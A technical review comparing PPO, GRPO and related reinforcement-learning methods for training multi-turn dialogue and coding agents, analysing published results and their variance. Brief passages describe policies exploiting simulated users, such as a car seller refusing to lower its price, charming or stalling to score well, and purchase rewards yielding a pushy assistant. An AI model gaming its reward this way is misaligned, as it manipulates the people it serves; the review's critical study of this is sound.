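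There is much less evidence about PPO for dialogue training with simulated users than for agents whose results can be checked automatically. For such agents, Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in 96 language-model training runs. In dialogue, *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two under the same reward, but only for one 7-billion-parameter model talking to one opponent. Other teams did not test PPO. Language models also tend to play the user, provide the reward and judge the results, so even a clear advantage for one method may not hold with human users.

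### Noise and exploitation in simulated conversations

Suppose 70% of simulated customers are patient and 30% are cross. After the model offers store credit, the conversation succeeds 90% of the time with a patient customer and 10% of the time with a cross one. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the mean reward is 0.66 and the variance is about 0.22. Differences between customers account for 60% of that variance, although the policy wrote the same message every time. If the customer's temper shows only in the reply to the offer, a critic that reads the conversation before that reply cannot remove this part of the variance.

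A simulator can give the critic the customer's hidden character as an input, which is not available for real customers. The critic's baseline can then be 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the character, instead of 0.66. This reduces the variance to 0.09 without adding bias.

Judging whole conversations adds more noise. One verdict on a pair of conversations gives at most one bit of information about all the messages in both. If a new policy would win 55% of comparisons with the old one, 100 verdicts estimate that figure with a standard error of 5 points, as large as its lead over an even 50%. Replacing the verdicts with a model that predicts the probability of winning removes the randomness of single verdicts. However, the model's errors recur in every batch, so more conversations do not average them out.

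A policy can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the simulated user. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation from its car-selling data in which a buyer with a $10,000 budget gives in after the seller states a price of $15,000 five times and offers nothing else. The task favours high sale prices, so a policy trained against buyers like this one would learn to refuse to lower its price, and a better critic would only help it learn this faster.

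Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 16 people to rate how natural 18 conversations seemed. The raters scored conversations with a trained policy as neutral or better 59% of the time, compared with 56% for conversations written by GPT, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trained policy evidently still wrote plausible dialogue, but these ratings don't measure whether real buyers would have accepted the same offers.

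### PPO's early record on text tasks

*LMRL Gym* is a benchmark of five text games and three dialogue tasks. In the dialogue tasks, the policy plays Twenty Questions, guesses a city or sells a car. All the trained policies were GPT-2 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

PPO generated its own conversations, with a limit of 100,000 samples. Its main competitors learned from existing ones. The simplest imitated all the recorded conversations, or only the best. A method called Monte Carlo returns trained a model to predict the reward that eventually followed each token, then used these predictions to favour promising tokens as the policy wrote. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) did much the same with bootstrapped predictions. In these scores, 50 is the average of the recorded data and 100 is the maximum:

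| Task | Imitation | Imitation of the best | Monte Carlo returns | ILQL | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Maze, position hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 |

Two of the games came in two versions, making ten tasks. PPO ranked first of the six trained methods on three tasks, all of them games, and third or fourth on each dialogue task. It did best on the endgames, winning 88.4% of games compared with 69.3% for Monte Carlo returns. Fresh data alone did not explain this result, since the imitation model won at most 41.3% when Abdulhai and colleagues trained it on games that PPO had played.

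The dialogue scores reflect poorly on PPO but support learned value functions fairly well, since the method that won on all three tasks used one, trained on observed returns without bootstrapping. PPO used λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. If the code applied these per token, as the paper's definition of an action implies, a temporal-difference error 100 tokens later contributed only 0.2% of its size to the advantage estimate. PPO's critic was also just one linear layer on top of the policy network. A modern critic with a longer horizon might have done considerably better.

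The instability appeared mainly in the maze, where PPO's reward sometimes rose and then collapsed. When the agent's position was hidden, PPO finished below the imitation model it started from. Abdulhai and colleagues tuned the KL penalty and added an imitation loss on some tasks, but did not find the cause of the instability. These results are weak evidence that PPO would collapse in conversation.

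The simulators may also have distorted the rankings. GPT-4, given only a few examples in its prompt, did badly on most of the games but scored 95.7 on Twenty Questions and 92.3 on Guess My City, higher than any trained policy. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect it did well on these two because they trained the simulators on conversations written by GPT-3.5, a related model.

### Covariate shift and REFUEL

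A common shortcut is to train the policy only on the last reply in recorded conversations. The policy is then never trained to continue from its own earlier messages. For example, a customer-service policy that usually asks for the order number first will often have to answer a customer who has just given one, which may rarely happen in the recordings. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, call this mismatch between the conversations in training and those in use covariate shift.

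Their method, REFUEL, trains on the policy's own conversations and has no critic. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. At that point it writes two alternative replies, y and y′, and continues each conversation to the end. A reward model scores the complete conversations as r and r′. If s is the conversation before the two replies, the loss is

L = { (1/η) · [ log( π(y | s) / π_old(y | s) ) − log( π(y′ | s) / π_old(y′ | s) ) ] − (r − r′) }²

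Here π_old is the policy that generated the data, and η sets the size of the update. To see where the loss comes from, let Q(s, y) be the expected final reward after reply y. Suppose the new policy should maximize Q minus 1/η times its KL divergence from the old policy. The best choice is

π(y | s) = π_old(y | s) · exp( ηQ(s, y) ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for y′ from the one for y cancels Z(s), the only part that would have required an estimate of how good the situation itself is. The remaining difference in Q is the average of r − r′, so the training code can use r − r′ as a regression target. If η is 1 and the two conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, the loss pushes the odds of the first reply over the second to rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65.

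The second conversation serves as a baseline. The two conversations are identical before the chosen turn, so randomness in the earlier turns cancels out, but randomness in the user's later answers remains. Ignoring any link between rewards and the size of the scores, using one sampled conversation as a baseline leaves twice the variance that a perfect critic would. The method also requires returning to the middle of a conversation and trying something else, which is easy with a simulated user but impossible with a real one.

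Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with Llama-3.1-70B-it as the user and conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 test prompts. REBEL, a single-turn method with the same form of loss, provided a useful set of baselines, because its versions differ from REFUEL in which replies they train and who wrote the earlier turns. The win rates were:

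| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last reply, recorded history | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| REBEL, last reply, own history | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REBEL, every turn, recorded history | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL (every turn, own history) | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

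Compared with the first row, using the policy's own history and training every turn each add 2.7 points on average, and doing both adds 5.1. Most of REFUEL's gain comes in the later turns, where covariate shift should hurt most. In the same test, Llama-3.1-70B-it had a higher average win rate against the original model (61.2%) than REFUEL did. It led REFUEL by 15 points at turn 1, but REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model was ahead by 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 at turn 5. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the pattern over all five turns is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

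The two effects were less additive in a second test, in which the user's questions came from recorded conversations and did not react to the policy's replies. Training every turn on history the policy did not generate can evidently hurt performance. On the same dataset, REBEL with recorded history won 70.4% of comparisons when it trained only the last reply and 34.4% when it trained every turn. REFUEL won 79.6%.

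Gao and colleagues also ran versions of RLOO and of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies. The best of these averaged 53.7% in the first test. The researchers chose not to run PPO because its critic needs too much memory. The REFUEL results are therefore good evidence that the policy should train on its own conversations, as it does in multi-turn PPO, but they provide no evidence about whether REFUEL would outperform PPO.

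### Learning from whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) keep the critic but change what it predicts. They train on judgements of which of two complete conversations is better. A single message can be hard to judge on its own. For example, an opening price that looks far too high may be part of a sound negotiating strategy.

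The usual approach converts comparisons between conversations into a score for each one, which assumes that preferences form a consistent ranking. Multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO) uses the comparisons directly. It compares two conversations generated by the current policy. Before each turn, the critic predicts the probability that the finished conversation will be preferred to another from the same policy, minus the KL penalty still to come. In theory, training converges to a policy that no other policy would beat more than half of the time, after allowing for the penalty. Because both conversations come from the same policy, the average win rate before the penalty stays at 50% even as the policy improves, so progress has to be measured against a fixed opponent.

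In practice, MTPO uses GAE over turns and a plain policy gradient with a KL penalty, without importance ratios or clipping. PPO's first gradient on a fresh batch would be identical if the advantages were the same. The results are therefore relevant to PPO's use of a turn-level critic, but not to its repeated updates on old data.

Shani and colleagues trained a simulated teacher to explain a topic to a simulated student, using models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Gemini Ultra, the Google model that had generated the original data, judged 1,000 conversations per comparison. In the MTPO-τ variant, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting model.

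| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF beats single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ beats multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Another single-turn baseline compared two candidate replies by continuing the conversation from each to its end and judging which conversation was better, so its training data reflected long-term effects. Multi-turn RLHF still beat it 59% of the time in tests with a different judge. Shani and colleagues point out that such estimates of long-term effects go out of date as the policy changes. A critic trained alongside the policy can, in principle, adjust to those changes.

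Comparing whole conversations may lose less information than expected. On the car-selling task, where the price gives an exact reward, ordinary policy-gradient training on the price scored 58.4 over five seeds, and MTPO scored 57.1 using only comparisons. When both methods used feedback models trained on preference data, the policy-gradient method (multi-turn RLHF) fell to 53.2, while MTPO scored 58.6.

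Simulation can also estimate a reply's long-term value. *CollabLLM* (2025) samples possible continuations of the conversation after a reply, scores each whole conversation against the user's goal, and rewards the reply accordingly. It then trains the model to distinguish replies that lead to good conversations from those that lead to bad ones. The method resembles Kazemnejad and colleagues' use of fresh continuations in place of a critic, but adds a simulated user. With four continuations, each with an even chance of success, the estimate has a standard error of 0.25. More continuations reduce that error, but not the error caused by a simulated user who reacts unrealistically.

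*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also simulates the rest of a conversation to teach a 7-billion-parameter model when to ask a clarifying question. If the conversation reaches the right answer, it becomes the preferred example for DPO, and otherwise the rejected one. On questions about financial documents, with 50 training examples, the model's answers after a clarification scored 57.2, compared with 43.5 after supervised training and 35.6 after ordinary DPO. With 250 examples, the scores were 62.0, 56.7 and 57.4, respectively. Chen and colleagues call PPO notoriously difficult to tune, and they compare their method with supervised training and DPO.

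### Iterative PPO

A company with many customers could avoid the simulator by learning from real conversations in large batches. Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, propose this for an assistant at Meta that suggests replies to a business's staff. The staff may send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The reward is 1 if the customer does what the business wants, such as buying something or leaving contact details. Each round has four steps:

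1. Deploy the current policy and record its conversations.
2. Train a model, Q, to predict the eventual reward from the conversation so far and the suggested reply.
3. Run ordinary single-turn PPO on the recorded situations, with Q as the reward model.
4. Deploy the new policy and start again.

Step 3 looks short-sighted because PPO optimizes one reply at a time. But Q already includes the expected effect on the rest of the conversation. Suppose that in some situation the old policy is equally likely to ask a question, with Q = 0.6, or to answer at once, with Q = 0.4. Its expected reward is 0.5. If PPO makes the question 80% likely, the expected reward rises to 0.56, assuming the old policy handles all later turns. Now let the new policy handle the next turn as well. If it is at least as good there by the same measure, the expected reward cannot fall, and the argument repeats until the conversation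 ends. So the new policy π′ is at least as good overall as the old policy π if, in every situation s,

Σₐ π′(a | s) · Q(s, a) ≥ Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is the standard policy improvement theorem. Their contribution is to use it to turn a multi-turn problem into single-turn problems that existing PPO software can solve.

This arrangement also shortens PPO's horizon to the tokens of one reply, and no customer takes part while PPO runs. The randomness of customers' answers therefore affects only the training of Q, where regression can average over many conversations, as it does in ArCHer. Q learns from observed rewards without bootstrapping. However, any error in Q biases every PPO update in that round.

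The theorem needs an accurate Q, including for replies that the old policy rarely wrote. Jiang and colleagues also analyse an approximate version. If Q is never wrong by more than ε, and PPO falls short of the best possible result by δ, the expected gain at each turn is at least

β · KL − δ − 2ε

where KL is the divergence between the old and new policies in that situation and β is the strength of the penalty on it. With ε = 0.05 and a small KL term, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.1 per turn. Over ten undiscounted turns, that is the entire range of the reward. Real losses would probably be far smaller, but the guarantee has little force unless Q is very accurate.

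If the deployed assistant almost always suggests the same kind of message, the data contain little about how customers respond to anything else, so Q is hard to estimate for other messages. PPO makes this problem worse because it reinforces replies with high Q estimates, including overestimates. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the model with random personas that vary its tone, length and use of emoji. But the data then come from a different policy from the one being evaluated, so learning Q requires bootstrapping, which the simple method avoids.

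The November 2025 version contains proofs and an invented conversation about a kitchen renovation, but no experimental results. At the time, the team was testing the assistant on live traffic. With real customers there would be no simulator to exploit, but the reward could still be badly chosen. The reward measures purchases rather than customers' satisfaction with them, so a method that worked as intended could still produce a pushy assistant.

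### PPO against GRPO in social dialogue

In SocialRL, two models play characters with private goals. In one scenario, Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster without spoiling the mood. After every message, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal and care for the relationship, and scores the message by how many criteria it meets. The weights on these qualities change during the conversation, with rapport counting for more early on and progress in the middle. The reward for the last turn also includes a score for the outcome. PPO uses a turn-level critic with λ = 0.95 and clips the probability ratio for each reply as a whole.

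In conversations with GPT-5.5, Qwen2.5-7B achieved its goal 9.9 percentage points more often after PPO than after multi-turn GRPO with the same rewards. Its relationship score was also 0.08 higher after PPO, on a scale from −1 to 1. The other dialogue studies lack such a comparison. However, Wei and colleagues found that the gap between PPO and GRPO can disappear at a larger batch size, so a single comparison is not enough to predict the result in another setup.

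The rewards seem to matter at least as much as the critic. Over four opponents, the full method averaged 52.3% on goals, compared with 42.3% for the untrained model. ArCHer, which has a critic but was rewarded only for the outcome, averaged 41.6%, no improvement over the untrained model. In Wang and colleagues' ablations, the per-turn rewards had the largest effect.

Their explanation for PPO's lead is that GRPO uses the same baseline for very different situations. If V(s) is the true value of the situation before a turn, b is the group's baseline for that turn and U is the score of the reply, GRPO's gradient has extra variance of about

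Σ over turns of E[ ‖U‖² · (V(s) − b)² ]

For example, half of the conversations might be friendly by the fifth turn, with a value of 0.8, and the other half arguments, with a value of 0.2. A baseline of 0.5 is wrong by 0.3 in both cases, which adds 0.09 times the squared score to the variance. Longer conversations have more time to diverge, so the effect should grow with the number of turns.

However, the derivation assumes that PPO's critic predicts the true value exactly. A real critic adds a term of the same form, with the critic's error in place of V(s) − b. In the example, PPO does better only if its critic's mean squared error is below 0.09. Pan and colleagues apply the same test by using the critic only when its explained variance is positive.

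Wang and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human ratings of 100 conversations. The correlation was 0.82 for individual messages and 0.93 for achieving the goal. This supports the automatic scores, but it does not show that a person in GPT-5.5's place would have responded the same way.

*MIMESIS* (2026) trains a user simulator, freezes it and then trains the agent against it with GRPO, without a critic. The simulator also produces the user's private thoughts, which the training code turns into coaching notes on individual replies. These notes give the agent feedback on each message, but their quality depends on the quality of the simulated thoughts.

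*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter user model trained on real dialogues, and checks whether the user model's conversations are about as long as those of real users. This check is a sensible minimum, but a simulated user could end conversations at the right time on average and still react wrongly to a particular reply. The evaluation also favours conversations that the simulated user is willing to continue, so a policy could score well by being charming or by taking a long time to solve the user's problem.

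## Reports from large training runs

Most of the dialogue studies trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The largest multi-turn runs that companies have described instead train agents for tasks such as coding, where a program can check the result. The companies explain in detail what broke and how they fixed it, but they rarely repeat a run with one thing changed, because a single run can occupy a cluster for days. If a model improved under PPO with a critic, that shows the method can work at that scale. It is much harder to tell whether the critic was responsible, since the same run usually also had new data, a new reward and new software. Teams are also more likely to write up successful runs.

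### T1

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The team, at Tencent, trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to work at a command line in a cloud sandbox. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of the many small networks in each layer, so about 10 billion parameters are active at a time. The critic is a second network of the same size. The two networks alternate on the same chips, and the team derived a formula to check in advance that each would fit in memory.

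Each update used 512 trajectories, one per task, with λ and γ both set to 1. The critic therefore served only as a baseline. With one attempt per task, there was no group average to use as another baseline. The reward was the number of automatic checks the agent passed, divided by 20, so passing ten checks earned 0.5 whether the task had ten checks or thirty. Yang and colleagues chose this reward because the model could not yet finish many of the tasks, and a pass-or-fail reward gave nearly all attempts at those tasks zero.

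They describe three PPO runs on the 122-billion-parameter model, tested on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Starting policy | Critic at the start | Training tasks | Reward | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (43.8%) | Untrained | 14,601 public tasks | Pass or fail | 47.2% |
| Supervised model (49.4%) | Pretrained | 37,484 synthetic tasks, unfiltered | Checks passed | 59.9% |
| Supervised model (49.4%) | Pretrained | 15,000 synthetic tasks, filtered | Checks passed | 64.0% |

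The T1 run in the last row differs from the run in the top row in every column, so the table cannot show how much of the difference came from the critic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the reward separately either. The two runs with a pretrained critic are easier to compare. At step 70, the unfiltered run scored 59.9% and the filtered run 61.8%, a difference of fewer than two tasks, so filtering may have mattered less than the final scores suggest.

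Nearly half of T1's 14.6-point gain came in the first ten updates, which took the score from 49.4% to 56.2%. The score then stayed between 55.1% and 57.3% until step 60, and reached 64.0% at step 110. The team tested a checkpoint every ten steps and reported the best, which slightly inflates the result. Scores also rose on two other tests, from 28.3% to 38.0% on a set of 100 harder terminal tasks and from 23.6 to 27.9 on a benchmark of longer ones, so the improvement is unlikely to be just luck.

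The turn limits in the tests are a bigger worry. Yang and colleagues give a maximum of 60 turns per attempt, yet T1 averaged 94.4 turns in their breakdown of the results. In two case studies, the supervised model had a limit of 100 turns and T1 had 500. If the headline scores also came from runs with different limits, some of the gain came from the extra turns and not from training.

T1 also tests long horizons less severely than its advertised 300 or more turns per task suggests. During training, the average trajectory grew from about 10 turns to 21, and from 11,500 tokens to about 18,000. To save time, the team launched 560 attempts per update, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, so the policy trained least on the long interactions where credit assignment is most difficult.

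### A good critic and a policy that did not improve

In the run with an untrained critic, explained variance began at −33.6, meaning that the variance of the critic's errors was about 35 times the variance of the returns. Explained variance was negative at 30 of the 58 logged steps. In the T1 run, explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

The pretrained critic came from that same pass-or-fail run. Yang and colleagues discarded the policy, kept the critic, and needed only two batches to adjust it to the new reward. A critic can therefore be reused after the policy, tasks and reward change. Those changes also make the two sets of figures hard to compare, because explained variance depends on how predictable the returns are, and counting checks may make them much more predictable.

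Suppose half of the tasks have 4 checks and half have 20, and the agent passes half of the checks on average, with a standard deviation of 15% of the checks. The average reward is 0.1 on the small tasks and 0.5 on the large ones. A critic that predicted reward from task size alone would have an explained variance of about 0.77, in the middle of T1's range, without distinguishing good turns from bad ones. In the team's real data, the number of checks ranged from very few to about 35, with a median of 4. A critic could probably predict much of this variation from the instructions. Fresh rollouts from the middle of trajectories, as in the tests by Kazemnejad and colleagues, would show whether T1's critic did more than estimate task size.

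In their introduction, Yang and colleagues also misstate the critic's learning rate as 30 times the policy's. The rates they list are 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the critic and 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the policy, a ratio of 15, which is the ratio to use when reproducing their recipe. According to their table of symbols, the critic's rate is 30 times a reference rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the policy's rate is twice that reference.

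In trial runs on a 27-billion-parameter model, the team sped up the critic's learning by raising its learning rate. Explained variance first became positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the reward stayed flat. The team's explanation is that a critic learns to predict whatever the reward function outputs. If nearly every attempt at a hard task receives zero reward, the critic can become very good at predicting zero, but the policy still gets no information about which failures came close.

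The arithmetic supports this, since subtracting the success rate as a baseline removes almost no noise when successes are rare. A critic that tracked progress within an attempt could remove more, but at a 2% success rate, a batch of 512 attempts would contain only about ten successes for it to learn from. The team worked on the tasks and the reward instead. That seems sensible, although the flat reward in those runs does not by itself show that the reward function was at fault.

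Yang and colleagues also note that T1's later gains, at steps 70 and 110, came when explained variance was highest. They infer that the policy makes its largest improvements only once the critic is well calibrated. The timing supports this only weakly, since the largest jump came in the first ten updates.

Another failure came from the software that manages the agent's history, not from PPO. When the history gets too long, the software has the model summarize it and continues from the summary. In one run, a mismatched length setting made 98.3% of the full summaries fail, so the agent continued with only a short fragment of its history. It repeated earlier work, and the average trajectory grew from 22 turns to 30. Someone looking only at the training curves might have concluded that the policy had learned to pad its trajectories for more reward and added a length penalty, which would not have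 fixed the summaries.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The importance ratio is supposed to measure how far the policy has moved since it generated the text. In a large run, though, one program optimized for speed generates the text and another computes the gradients, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. This training–inference mismatch has two main causes in T1, and both get worse over many turns.

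One cause is the conversion between text and tokens, because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. A policy might generate "undo" as two tokens, "un" and "do", where the tokenizer would normally use one. Agent software often stores each message as text and converts the whole history back into tokens before the next turn. The trainer may then score a token that the policy did not generate, after a history that differs from the policy's actual input. Changing the spacing of a tool call or using a chat template that deletes old reasoning has the same effect.

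T1 addresses this by keeping the original tokens. The program records the exact tokens the policy sampled, joins the turns and masks all tokens the policy did not generate. In a check of 1,402 samples, no token that contributed to the gradient had changed. However, for 2.6% of tokens in the audited run, the trainer used the original tokens as context, while the sampler had used the converted ones.

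The other cause is specific to mixtures of experts. In each of T1's 48 layers, the router scores 256 experts and selects the eight with the highest scores. If the eighth and ninth have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference between the two programs can swap them. The trainer then updates a network slightly different from the one that generated the text. With 48 selections per token and roughly 10,000 sampled tokens in a long trajectory, some swaps are almost inevitable.

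To prevent this, the sampler records which experts it used, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router continues to learn. The record takes about 1.5 kilobytes per token, and making it slows generation by less than 3%.

Together, the remedies cut the average gap between the two log-probabilities from 0.021 to 0.013 per token, so the probabilities of a typical token differ by about 1.3% instead of 2.1%. This reduction matters more over a whole trajectory. If the gaps were independent and normally distributed, their sum over 10,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 instead of 2.6. At one standard deviation, the probability of the whole trajectory would be off by a factor of 5 instead of 14. PPO does not multiply the ratios together, but turn-level methods that do would be affected to some extent.

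Part of the measured gap of 0.013 comes from ordinary learning rather than the mismatch, because T1 generates each batch with the policy from one update earlier, as Yang and colleagues explain in an appendix. They report the gap only with both remedies or with neither, so the contribution of each is unknown. The remedies clearly make the ratios more accurate, but it is unclear how much of the 14.6-point gain depended on them, because the paper does not compare the rewards of two runs that differ only in whether they use the remedies.

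Expert replay also distorted the KL penalty, because the reference model chooses its own experts and its probabilities therefore differ from the policy's even before training begins. The team turned the penalty off so that the policy would not be penalized for this difference. T1 could probably do without the penalty because programs checked its work. Zheng and colleagues found the penalty essential for keeping their dialogue model stable, so a team that trains a mixture-of-experts model against a learned reward model would need a way to keep it.

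Removing the critic would not remove the mismatch. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio et al., 2026), a report on Cognition's coding model, describes it as one of the most troublesome problems the team met in asynchronous training, where generation continues while the weights change. The team also replays the experts' routing, as did the developers of Composer 2, a coding model trained on groups of attempts in the manner of GRPO, which has no critic.

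### SAO and GLM-5.2

Hou and colleagues tolerate more mismatch and try to limit its effects. Several versions of the policy can contribute to one SAO trajectory, so recomputing the original probabilities would mean storing many old versions. The training code instead uses the probability that the sampler recorded for each token. It then drops the token from the update if its ratio falls outside a fixed range, 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for coding. This removes tokens with a negative advantage and a huge ratio, such as the ratio of 900 in the earlier example, which ordinary PPO clipping would keep.

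The critic's gradients were also unstable and far larger than the policy's. Hou and colleagues traced most of the excess to the critic's attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones. They froze those layers and trained the expert layers, reasoning that the original model could already identify relevant text. They also pretrained the critic on a lot of data and updated it twice for every policy update.

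SAO's version of GAE skips the text that tools return. The last token of one reply connects directly to the first token of the next:

δ = r + γV(start of next reply) − V(end of this reply)

Skipping tokens the policy did not write matters when λ is below 1. SAO uses length-adaptive GAE with α = 1.5, so λ is 1 − 1/15,000 for a trajectory of 10,000 tokens. If GAE stepped through a 15,000-token error log one token at a time, every later TD error would lose 63% of its weight in the advantages of tokens before the log. With the skip, GAE treats the log as a single step.

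The ablations cover the mathematics agent, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run Python:

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| SAO, one critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| SAO, attention not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| VAPO, without SAO's clipping | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Running average in place of the critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |
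| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% |

Clipping made the biggest difference, raising GRPO's score by 9.3 points on AIME and 16 on BeyondAIME. Switching from clipped GRPO to full SAO added another 3.8 and 4.0 points. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its scores come from a much shorter run. VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps, even though it has a critic. Stability depended more on how the method handled stale tokens than on whether it had a critic.

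The critic's lead over clipped GRPO also seems to depend on how the critic is trained. Averaged over the two tests, full SAO scores 86.1% and clipped GRPO 82.2%. SAO's average falls to 82.4% with one critic update instead of two, and to 82.6% with unfrozen attention, so either change removes nearly the whole lead. Some of this may be chance, since unfreezing attention lowers the score by 6.7 points on AIME but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME. Hou and colleagues also call skipping the tool output and the scale of pretraining essential, but their ablations don't cover either.

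The running average barely improved on the starting model. It used the last eight rewards for each prompt, which may be badly out of date if the prompt rarely recurs. Hu et al. and Ruan et al. got good results from other critic-free methods that sample each prompt once, so this failure does not show that all such methods fail.

SAO and clipped GRPO performed about equally well for roughly the first 400 steps, and then SAO pulled ahead. Also at about step 400, explained variance became clearly higher with two critic updates than with one. This fits the idea that the critic needs time to become useful, as it did in the experiments of Bai and colleagues. As in other comparisons of this kind, the critic-based run also covered more problems per update, with 128 prompts in each batch of 128 trajectories, compared with GRPO's 16 prompts with eight attempts each.

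On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the agent could take up to 300 turns. The starting model solved 23.0%, clipped GRPO 27.0% and SAO 29.8%. SAO solved 14 more problems than clipped GRPO, but each score has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of problems alone, so this is modest evidence for the critic. The comparison is still more informative than most results at this scale, because both methods used the same clipping.

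Hou and colleagues also simulated users whose tastes change. The policy wrote short texts while a judge model rewarded first a cute style, then a melodramatic one, then a classical one. After each change, SAO recovered faster than a method that subtracted the average of the last 128 rewards. A critic can learn that a style is no longer rewarded, while the average still includes rewards from before the change. The task used single replies and a model as judge, so it is only a first step towards learning from real users.

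Hou and colleagues also report that SAO was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a leading developer found the method practical. But all the published experiments use the 30-billion-parameter model, so they don't show what the critic contributed to GLM-5.2.

*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes another large agent trained by PPO with a critic, in this case to operate graphical interfaces. The training used critic pretraining and separate λ values for the policy and critic, both used by Yuan and colleagues, along with length-adaptive GAE. The T1, SAO and UI-TARS-2 teams all pretrained their critics, which is some evidence in favor of the practice, but their choices were not independent because such teams read one another's papers.

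### Large runs that rely on average rewards

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest example of a large run without a critic. Composer 2 is the coding agent of Cursor, a code-editor company, and is built on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Training compares a fixed number of attempts at each prompt. Like Liu and colleagues, the team does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because when all attempts are equally correct, doing so would turn tiny differences in behaviour into large advantages.

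Composer 2's trajectories can be very long. When the context fills up, the model writes a summary and continues from it, several times if necessary. Every token in the chain, including the summaries, gets credit from the same final reward. Performance rose steadily throughout training despite this crude credit assignment, which a critic is supposed to improve on. The share of tasks solved in at least one of several attempts also rose, which suggests that the model was learning to solve new tasks as well as becoming more reliable on those it could already solve. The finished model scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench and 73.7% on a multilingual set of software problems.

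Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) is less clear about whether training used a critic. SWE-2 is a coding agent built on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a penalty for the cost of the attempt. Cognition names four advances in its training: the cost penalty, a "length-weighted reward baseline", faster generation, and more and better tasks. It does not list a critic, but the run may still have used one. Cognition's November post on the next version, *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), describes the method as "pure reinforcement learning", which could mean training with or without a critic.

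A length-weighted average reward equals the optimal single baseline b* described earlier if squared scores grow in proportion to length. Using this average as the baseline also makes the advantages sum to zero over all tokens, which removes the imbalance that Ruan and colleagues corrected by normalizing over tokens. Cognition reports that its baseline, in use since SWE-1.6, made training significantly more stable.

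The account of SWE-1.7, whose recipe SWE-2 builds on, also explains a kind of collapse that a better critic would not prevent. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. If the policy samples the rarest one and the attempt fails, the update makes that token less likely and raises the logits of the other two in proportion to their probabilities. The logit of the most likely token therefore rises more than twice as much as that of the second. Over many updates, the policy puts too much probability on the tokens that were already most likely and stops exploring. Pan and colleagues reduced the problem by never sampling the least likely tokens.

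The final scores of these agents are weak evidence about their training methods. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, reinforcement learning raised T1 from 49.4% to 64.0% and SWE-2 from 88.3% to 92.8%. T1 gained more, but its starting model had far more room to improve, and SWE-2's had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning.

A fairer comparison would change only the method and keep the model, tasks, reward and hardware the same. Yang and colleagues ran a close version of this comparison before they committed to PPO. They trained with GRPO on T1's tasks, using the same reward and number of chips. GRPO scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20, and its training reward showed no trend. PPO scored 56.2% at step 10, a lead of four tasks out of 89. They preferred PPO because of the known drawbacks of group sampling: identical rewards within a group, fewer tasks per update and waiting for the slowest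 attempt.

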